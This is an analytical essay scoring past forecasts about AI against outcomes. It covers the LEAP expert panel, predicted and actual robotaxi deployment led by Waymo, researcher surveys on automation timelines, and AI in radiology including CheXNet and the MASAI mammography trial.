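The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, is the most careful of the three projects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly rounds. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its organisers weight the experts' answers to match the wider group they invited, since people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

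Experts earn up to $2,000 a year, with prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each round. Panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for most quantities. The organisers publish the resolution criteria with each question and use scoring rules under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The same panel answered the four questions below, two on mathematics and two on AI use, so the forecasts can be compared.

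| Question | Median expert forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027, 75% at the end of 2030 | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solutions announced in September and November 2026 |
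| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | 4.1% in November 2024 |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 7% in 2027, 20% in 2030 | About 0.5% in November 2026, counting Waymo only |

The experts' FrontierMath forecasts were too low, but the result of 40.7% was just under the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%. If the forecast rises in a straight line from 31% to 55%, it reaches 40.7% in about October 2026, so the score came about ten months early. The AI Digest respondents had been closer, even though they made their forecasts half a year earlier. The LEAP organisers had shown their panelists a starting score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, while the AI Digest survey's updated figure was 24%.

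The Millennium Prize question produced a much larger error. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered. Williams (2026) describes what happened next in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

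Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI alone, while Williams credits a mathematician working with it. The panel's question covers both cases if most of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important and that the solution probably needed it.

A straight line between the panel's forecasts of 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 crosses 50% in mid-2038. That date includes some waiting time, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians, before it awards a prize. Even with two years subtracted, the panel was about ten years too cautious.

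In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The more hopeful often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his team and its collaborators were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year to 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The more doubtful experts mostly ignored him or dismissed company announcements in general. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

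Hassabis was late by only a couple of months, although another company got there first. His statement was a company target for a capability, and it was more accurate than the independent panel's forecast. Companies know directly what their unreleased systems can do, which probably helps them predict capabilities more than it helps them predict what customers and regulators will do.

### A correct forecast for the wrong reason

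The Clay institute's waiting period also affects how the question will resolve. The panel's organisers rely on the institute's reports, and if they wait for it to formally recognise a solution, the answer for the end of 2027 will be "no". The median expert's 10% would then earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question were only whether AI would help to find a proof by that date, the same 10% would score 0.81.

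In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel's first report, explains that he read the prize rules and put the chance for 2027 at 2%, because a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, largely because he took Hassabis seriously. His 2027 forecast was about an institution's procedure, while his 2030 forecast was mainly about AI, so a question that combines the two can reward someone who is badly wrong about the technology.

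### Robotaxis and working hours

The panel's forecasts of use are harder to score, and the two in the table point in different directions. For robotaxis, the organisers estimated that people in the United States take about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, which is about 0.5% of that market. To reach the experts' forecast of 7% for 2027, that share would have to grow roughly thirteenfold within a year or so. To reach their 20% for 2030, it would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for four years. Other operators make the total robotaxi share somewhat larger than Waymo's, but the 2027 forecast already looks far too high.

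Superforecasters were much more cautious, with medians of 2% for 2027 and 8% for 2030. If today's half a percent doubled every year, it would reach about 8% at the end of 2030. Their caution made them less accurate on benchmarks in the persuasion tournament, but it seems to be an advantage here. On the other questions in the table, the superforecasters and the experts largely agreed.

Mayland's own figure for 2027 was 2.2%. He guessed that the typical expert had tied the growth of robotaxis too closely to progress in AI and had thought too little about local rules, factory capacity and the money needed for vehicles. He compared AI capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Many of the optimistic experts did extrapolate. One calculated carefully from Waymo's fleet and got 1.4% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, then raised the numbers, expecting that Tesla could deploy five times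 as many cars.

The experts' forecast for working hours may have been too low. The organisers told them that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours in September 2024, and their median forecast was 4% by the end of 2025. The researchers behind the estimate later revised their method and put the share at 4.1% for November 2024, so usage had probably reached the forecast level a year early. As with the AI Digest revenue question, the forecasters started from a figure that was too low.

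It is hard to say more because 4.1% is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Researchers estimate it by asking workers how much they use AI, and the uncertainty in today's value is larger than the growth the panel expected over fifteen months. One panelist also pointed out that if AI cuts a five-hour job to half an hour, the survey might record either half an hour or five hours of assisted work. If it records half an hour, better AI could lower the figure.

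Murphy and colleagues also dropped a deployment question on how many classroom hours American pupils would spend with AI tutors, because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways. If no suitable survey of working hours appears, the organisers will ask the panel to estimate the current value, and will judge the forecasts against that estimate. Forecasts about FrontierMath can be checked against published scores as long as Epoch AI keeps releasing them.

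Questions about jobs have a different weakness, because even an exactly correct forecast doesn't show whether AI caused the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain a small share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies. Some panelists attributed the small share to AI, while others gave different reasons.

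The panelists have since raised their expectations a little. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will have been by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They answered the repeated question before either of the Millennium Prize solutions appeared.

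### Sixty-nine years between two answers

The longest gap between forecasts of capability and deployment comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which the organisers defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2116 for full automation of labour, which they defined as machines doing the same for every occupation.

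Sarma and colleagues interpret the difference as an expected lag, arguing that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have understood full automation that way, perhaps imagining the last surgeon or priest leaving work and the laws and habits that would have to change first. A lag of 69 years would be long even compared with that of electric power, but automating every job is a much larger change.

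The survey's wording counts against this reading. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Taken literally, the two questions should therefore have had nearly the same answer, and the second date certainly should not have been later.

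The alternative explanation is a framing effect, like the one in the 2016 survey, where equivalent wordings produced different answers. The word "tasks" may bring to mind a list of things that computers are getting better at, while "occupations" may bring to mind a particular person whose job looks hard to replace. Sarma and colleagues report that wording can shift the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. That is far less than 69 years, so a framing effect would have to be unusually strong to explain the gap.

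The gap looks unreliable as a forecast of delay for two other reasons. One year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years, and nothing learned about technology adoption between the two surveys could justify cutting the expected lag by 35 years. The dates also depend partly on curve fitting. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods considered horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, the last of which ends in 2073, so the 2116 date depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers drew beyond 2073.

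LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives a rough check. It also refers to occupations, but only those that are not primarily physical. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the overall median to about 2057. The comparison is loose, because the respondents and year differed and LEAP's question left out physical work. But 2057 is about sixty years earlier than 2116, which suggests that the word "occupation" does not by itself push forecasts into the next century. Including physical jobs and requiring machines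 to be able to do every job may account for more of the gap.

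## What was forecast for self-driving cars, and what happened?

Self-driving cars have a longer record of dated predictions than almost any other use of AI, from company executives as well as people with no commercial stake. The modern effort began as a test of capability in 2004, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a prize to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. None of the 15 entrants finished, and the best covered about seven miles. A Stanford team won the next race, in 2005, and came second in 2007 on a 60-mile urban course where the cars had to obey traffic laws and merge into traffic. Members of the Stanford team went to work for Google in 2009 (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). Their project later became Waymo, now a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet.

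By 2007, researchers had shown the capability in a test. The forecasts that followed were about the later stages, and many concerned robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver inside.

### What the companies promised

The table lists eight well-known promises made from 2012 to 2019, six of which Rinehart recounts. For promises still unmet at the end of 2025, the timing error is a minimum, calculated as if they had been met in 2026.

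| Who and when | Promise | Stage | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars within five years | Offered to the public | Waymo opened a driverless service near Phoenix in October 2020 | +3 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2013 | Tesla makes self-driving cars by 2016 | Reliable enough to sell | Not by the end of 2025 | At least +10 |
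| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His son will not need a driving licence in late 2019 | Offered to the public | Near Phoenix in 2020, across San Francisco in 2024 | +1 or +5 |
| Wang Jing, Baidu, 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers by 2020 | Reliable enough to sell | Driverless taxi rides from 2022, but no such car on sale by the end of 2025 | +2 or at least +6 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars within five years | Widely used | Not by the end of 2025 | At least +5 |
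| Ford, 2016 | Mass production of cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Reliable enough to sell | Ford stopped backing its self-driving partner in 2022 | At least +5 |
| General Motors (GM), 2018 | The same by 2019 | Reliable enough to sell | GM closed its self-driving unit, Cruise, in 2024 | At least +7 |
| Musk, 2019 | A Tesla without steering wheel or pedals in about two years | Reliable enough to sell | Not by the end of 2025 | At least +5 |

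All eight events came late or have not happened. Even with the more lenient score for each promise, the average error is almost five years, although the promised dates were only about four years away on average. Because every error is in the same direction, the average error is entirely bias.

In a talk in March 2015, Urmson said that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy didn't get one. He didn't name a service or a place, so how far off he was depends on what counts. If the first public service anywhere counts, his date was about a year too early. But a taxi service in suburban Arizona isn't enough to let a teenager give up driving. Waymo first offered something close to a substitute in a large city in 2024, in San Francisco.

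A list of famous promises probably overstates how often companies miss, for the reason given earlier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) provides a better sample in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, which reprints twenty predictions by car and technology executives that he had collected by 2017, before anyone knew the outcomes. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. None of those had come true by then, though the executives had retracted some.

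In October 2024, Musk said that Tesla would start fully autonomous driving without supervision in Texas and California in 2025. Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, counted this as the eleventh year in a row that Musk had put the same milestone a year away. Scott Alexander suspected survey respondents of a similar habit, but the evidence is stronger for Musk, because his forecast date moved a year later with each year that passed.

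### From one suburb to fifteen cities

Waymo opened the first driverless service for the general public in October 2020, in the Phoenix area. Waymo's service grew slowly for more than three years and then very fast.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week | US cities or areas served |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | First public driverless rides | 1 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
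| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| September 2026 | No national figure | About 14 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | 15 |

The 2025 and March 2026 ride counts come from *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (Levin). The February count and the total of fifteen cities come from *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), which also reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. The valuation was also a forecast, because it came to about $8,400 per ride given in 2025, which makes sense only if the investors expected rides to multiply many times over.

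City counts are a rough measure of availability. When Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) put the total at 14 and noted that the service covered only part of each city. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas on the same day. The area served can also grow while the number of cities stays the same. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reported an expansion within a single week in October that was almost as large as the whole corridor from San Francisco to San Jose, which Waymo had opened a year earlier.

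Other operators are smaller or harder to compare. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. That October, Musk said the fleet would reach 500 by the end of December. By November he was talking about doubling it, which would have meant about 60 cars. He had also named six more cities for 2025, but Tesla was not operating in any of them by the end of the year. Levin found in March 2026 that only a limited number of Tesla's cars were running without an employee on board. Amazon's Zoox runs purpose-built vehicles without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. It reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025, the level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese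 cities.

Self-driving cars launched later than forecast, and their widespread use is running later still. Brin's forecast of the first launch missed by three years, and Urmson's, read generously, missed by one. Zimmer's forecast was about a large share of trips, and its error is still growing. If Waymo's share of American ride-hailing trips, now roughly half a percent, doubled every year, driverless cars would pass 50% around the middle of 2033. If Lyft followed the national pattern, Zimmer's forecast would have been about twelve years too early. The error would be larger if growth slowed as the share rose, as it does on an S-curve.

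Whether a forecast looks accurate depends on the location as much as on the stage of deployment. Waymo may already carry around a quarter of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco, so a forecast of 25% would look about right there but far too early for the country as a whole.

### Ten cities at even odds

Forecasters who weren't selling cars also made some very bad predictions. Rinehart cites a Business Insider projection of ten million autonomous vehicles on the roads by 2020. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, so the projection was far too high unless it included cars that only assist a driver.

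Early in 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to use a self-driving ride service in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He lowered it to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017, and to less than 50% in 2018.

He lost every bet. In July 2023 only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly qualified. Cruise ran limited services in several other cities, with waiting lists and, in San Francisco, restricted hours for many users, but even a generous count came to fewer than ten cities. Waymo reached its tenth city in February 2026, so the timing error was a little over two and a half years. A 60% forecast of something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.01 for a sceptic's forecast of 10%.

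Looking back in 2023, Christiano disagreed that the sceptics had simply been right. He thought 30–40% would have been reasonable in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his own 60%. He argued that the technology and the rules were by then good enough for deployment to begin, so the exact year of the tenth city depended on accidents of timing such as the pandemic, which had hit ride-hailing hard. The sceptics could reply that their doubts were about such accidents, and that long projects meet more delays than anyone can name in advance. Christiano partly agreed. He had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and concluded that he should have given more weight to a consensus based on obstacles that specialists found hard to put into words.

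He also disputed the common view that everyone in 2016 was too optimistic. Most technical people he had asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. If his sample was typical, the promises in the table above did not reflect what engineers believed. High company valuations don't prove general optimism either, because an investor who gives a technology a one-in-five chance may still pay a great deal for it if success would be valuable enough.

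The sceptics Christiano talked to were therefore right about 2023, but the wait was shorter than many of them expected. By 2026 he thought self-driving cars had spread faster than most technical people had expected ten years before, though he placed the outcome at only about the 20th percentile of his own expectations.

His next forecast was much better. In July 2023 he gave a median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, until members of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Some of his original bets had required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and for that he gave three and a half years. Within a minute of first posting these forecasts, he had raised the first by half a year and the second by a full year, and he warned readers that this showed how unstable they were. Waymo's tenth city opened one month after his median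 date. Some of the new services still had waiting lists, so in 2026 he guessed that a fair date for reaching the ten-city mark would be a little under three years after his forecast. In 2023 he could watch a working service expand, whereas in 2016 he had been guessing when one would exist.

### How a sceptic can be too slow

Brooks has made the most complete set of public forecasts on the subject. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and has founded several robot companies, so he knows the field, but he doesn't build cars. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reviews the full list.

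| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Service in ten major cities, with cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Ten cities in February 2026, with cars that serve only as taxis |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 cities |
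| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within an area of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco in 2024, on a loose definition |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | None |

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given, so it is right even if the event never happens. A later date makes the forecast safer but less informative. Brooks's good record on such forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same number of correct exact dates would be, and his one large miss counts for more. He expected eleven years between a service with fixed stops and one that picks people up where they like, but Waymo never needed fixed stops. He admits that Waymo offered something that "looks and feels like" a pick-up-anywhere service in San Francisco eight years before his date.

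Whether it was a miss depends on what "driverless" means. Brooks says that in 2018 it meant the car needed no human help. Waymo's cars can get guidance from remote staff, for instance at a traffic light that has lost power, and he has long refused to call that driverless. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. But when he scored the 50-city prediction in 2026, he relaxed the definition to include services with remote help, and under that definition his 2032 prediction failed.

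Brooks wrote that companies don't say how often remote staff help their cars, but that people believe it is every few miles. Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission now give a partial figure. In the third quarter of 2026, the company reported 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car, or about one for every 200 miles (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This count may leave out advice to moving cars, but it suggests that remote help is much rarer than every few miles.

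Brooks called the 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. Waymo has since reached fifteen cities and lists fifteen more as coming, so it would now have to grow a little more than threefold. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

He says he was slightly too optimistic overall about cars, robots and spaceflight. For example, he expected some city to remove human drivers from a district by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is at serious risk of failing. He had predicted a product eight years later than it arrived, but he probably expected this change in how cities work too soon.

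### Half of all cars by 2060

Todd Litman, a transport analyst at the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, has forecast when self-driving cars will replace ordinary ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) expects half of new vehicles to be autonomous in 2045 at the earliest, and half of all vehicles on the road in 2060.

Litman bases his forecast on how earlier vehicle technologies spread. Cars cost more, last longer and are more heavily regulated than phones or cameras, so new features take decades to reach most of them. This explains the 15-year gap between his two dates. Even when half of new cars can drive themselves, most cars on the road still cannot, and owners would have to scrap working vehicles to speed up the change. Litman attributes the more optimistic forecasts partly to the forecasters' financial interests and partly to their use of digital cameras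 and smartphones as comparisons.

Nobody can score these dates yet, and because Litman has been revising the report since 2013, a score would need the figures from older editions. He forecasts privately owned cars as well as taxis, and he thinks most of the benefits require level 5 autonomy, which means driving anywhere in all normal conditions. Waymo's service is closer to level 4, which works only under set conditions, such as within a mapped area. A robotaxi also makes far more trips than a private car. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and provides half a million rides a week, or about 18 rides per car per day. Driverless cars could therefore take a large share of urban trips long before they make up a large share of vehicles. Litman's projection could be right about the fleet and still mislead someone who wants to know about taxi drivers' jobs.

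### Two crowds and a loose definition

Volunteer forecasters have also answered dated questions about self-driving cars. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes a tournament that ran from July 2017 to August 2018 with nearly 1,600 people. Eight of its 17 questions were about autonomous vehicles.

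The crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight questions. It gave a 70% chance that GM would test a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, and GM did not. It gave a chance of up to 90% that there would be fewer than ten accident reports in California in the first half of 2018, and there were 26. The forecasters could change their answers, and on most questions their forecasts became more accurate as news came in. The executives in the first table did not have to publish a new probability every month, and they did not lose points for outdated ones.

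In November 2017 the tournament's crowd gave about a 75% chance that Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. By early 2018 the figure had fallen to 15%. Most people who took a firm view expected legal worries and public mistrust to hold the company back. In March the organisers resolved the question as "yes", under rules that counted Waymo's programme for selected early riders and allowed a safety employee in the car as long as that person wasn't in the driver's seat.

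The crowd's 15% forecast on that question received a Brier score of 0.72, which is very poor. If the rules had required a service that anyone could use with no employee on board, the answer would have been "no" and the same forecast would have scored 0.02. Waymo opened that kind of service 27 months after the deadline. The crowd was right to doubt the event most people would have had in mind, but because of the question's wording, the forecast became one of the crowd's two clear failures.

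Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked on Metaculus whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. The crowd's last forecast was 1%, and the answer was "no". That is little evidence of foresight, since it was clear by the last weeks that no such service existed. Zoox opened to the public there in September 2025, less than a year and a half after the deadline. Its rides were still free at the end of that year, so under a strict reading they might not have counted as commercially available even then. Metaculus users now give an 85% chance to the same event by May 2029.

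### A million rides a week

Waymo's targets have a better record than the promises of the 2010s. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It promised five more cities for 2026 and had opened all five by February. These were short-term targets from a company that already had a working service and could repeat in a new city most of what it had done in the last one.

Waymo's current target is harder to meet. Levin reports that one of the company's chief executives told Bloomberg it was aiming for one million rides a week by the end of 2026. At the time, weekly rides had just doubled in eleven months, so doubling them again in nine looked ambitious but possible.

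Growth then slowed. In California, which had about two-thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring, Hubbard calculates that weekly rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June and about 288,000 in July and August. The fall coincided with a halt to freeway driving from May until the end of July. In September weekly rides recovered to a record of about 357,000, up 50% from a year earlier but only 8% from April. Over the same quarter, the area that Waymo reported to the state more than tripled while rides fell by 3%, so permission to serve more places didn't immediately bring in more passengers. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors about Waymo's new vehicle but gave no ride count.

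The latest national figure, from November, is still "more than half a million". The September total was about 540,000 if California kept its two-thirds share, and somewhat higher if the new cities elsewhere grew faster. If growth had continued at the previous year's pace, the count would have passed 800,000 in November, and Waymo would almost certainly have announced it. To reach a million, the company now needs to nearly double its rides in under four weeks, just after California barred its cars from freeways, so it will almost certainly miss its target. If it reaches a million during 2027, the forecast will have been off by about a year, far less than the forecasts of the 2010s.

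*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company had 4,000 cars and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027, a fivefold increase in 14 months. The fleet slightly more than doubled over the previous 14 months, from about 1,800 cars in August 2025, according to an estimate that Brooks quotes. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an intermediate goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would be enough for a million rides a week at today's 125 rides per car.

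If Waymo meets its fleet plan in full and keeps every car as busy as now, it would give about 2.5 million rides a week at the end of 2027. That would be 2.6% of American ride-hailing trips, assuming it sends none of the cars to London or Tokyo, where it also plans to operate. The LEAP experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7% for all operators, which was more optimistic than Waymo's own expansion plan.

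## What was forecast for AI in medical imaging, and what happened?

The best-known forecast about AI in medical imaging is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In late 2016 he told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He worked for Google at the time but had no product to announce, so his forecast is closer to an independent one than to a company target, such as the dates car companies announced for self-driving cars.

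The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could diagnose from images, but his advice to stop training people depended on many things outside his field. It also relied on an unstated deployment forecast, that hospitals would soon use AI in place of radiologists. The table measures each forecast's error from 2021, Hinton's five-year date. Measured from his ten-year limit, which ran out this autumn, each error would be five years smaller.

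| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds breast cancer on screening X-rays as well as radiologists | Shown in a trial in 2023 | +2 |
| AI reads medical images in general better than radiologists | Not yet | At least +5 |
| Hospitals use AI in place of radiologists (implied) | Only a few narrow systems work without a doctor | At least +5 |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists (implied) | The US has about 10% more than in 2016, and a shortage | At least +5 |

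Hinton has since revised the forecast. He told the New York Times reporter Steve Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, 2025). He expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to do most image interpretation within a few years, making radiologists much more efficient. In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had been off by about a factor of three, which would move his five-year date to about 2031.

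Limiting the claim to image analysis helps to explain why radiologists kept their jobs, but it doesn't make the capability forecast correct, because that forecast was about image analysis from the start. The 2025 version is a different kind of forecast because it predicts a share of use, with a radiologist still involved. Its timeframe, "a few years", is too vague to score.

### What CheXNet did and did not show

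A year after Hinton's remark, a Stanford group seemed to have proved him right. *CheXNet* (2017) describes a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The researchers compared its labels for 420 other X-rays with those of four radiologists, who had between 4 and 28 years of experience. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are right. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference, though the best radiologist scored 0.442.

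The CheXNet researchers did not check which patients actually had pneumonia. They treated each reader's labels in turn as the correct answers and scored everyone else against them, so a radiologist's score was the average of comparisons with three colleagues and with CheXNet. F1 is the same whichever of two readers is treated as correct, so the radiologists' average F1 with one another can be calculated from the published scores. It was about 0.37, against 0.435 with CheXNet. The experiment therefore showed that CheXNet agreed with a typical radiologist more than another radiologist did, on a question about which radiologists often disagree.

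The test was also narrower than a radiologist's job. The readers saw only a frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and neither they nor the network had the patient's history. Another weakness was that software had extracted the training labels from written reports. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, had a radiologist inspect about 700 images from this collection and another, and found significant problems, including labels that grouped medically different cases.

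The Stanford group ran a better comparison the next year. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, tested a successor to CheXNet against nine radiologists on 14 findings, this time using the majority vote of three chest specialists as the correct answer. The network was better than the radiologists on one finding, worse on three, and not significantly different on the other ten, including pneumonia, where CheXNet's lead had made it famous. It labelled the 420 images in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average. Articles still repeat the earlier pneumonia result. For example, Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, when it had beaten only the average of four individuals.

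### An earlier generation of software

Good results in reading tests had misled hospitals before. American regulators approved computer aids for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for them in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used them on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Early trials had suggested that the aids made radiologists more accurate.

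Clinical data did not support this. Mousa describes an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, in which the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. The software was deployed early but never brought the expected benefit, so a forecaster who predicted only the share of mammograms read with computer help would have looked right for more than a decade.

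### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on the current generation of AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

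In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

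*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last screening).

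| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

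AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. About as many women in the AI group (772) as in the other group (765) were called back but turned out not to have cancer.

The main outcome was interval cancers, because screening is supposed to catch tumours before they cause symptoms. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces a news release saying that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established.

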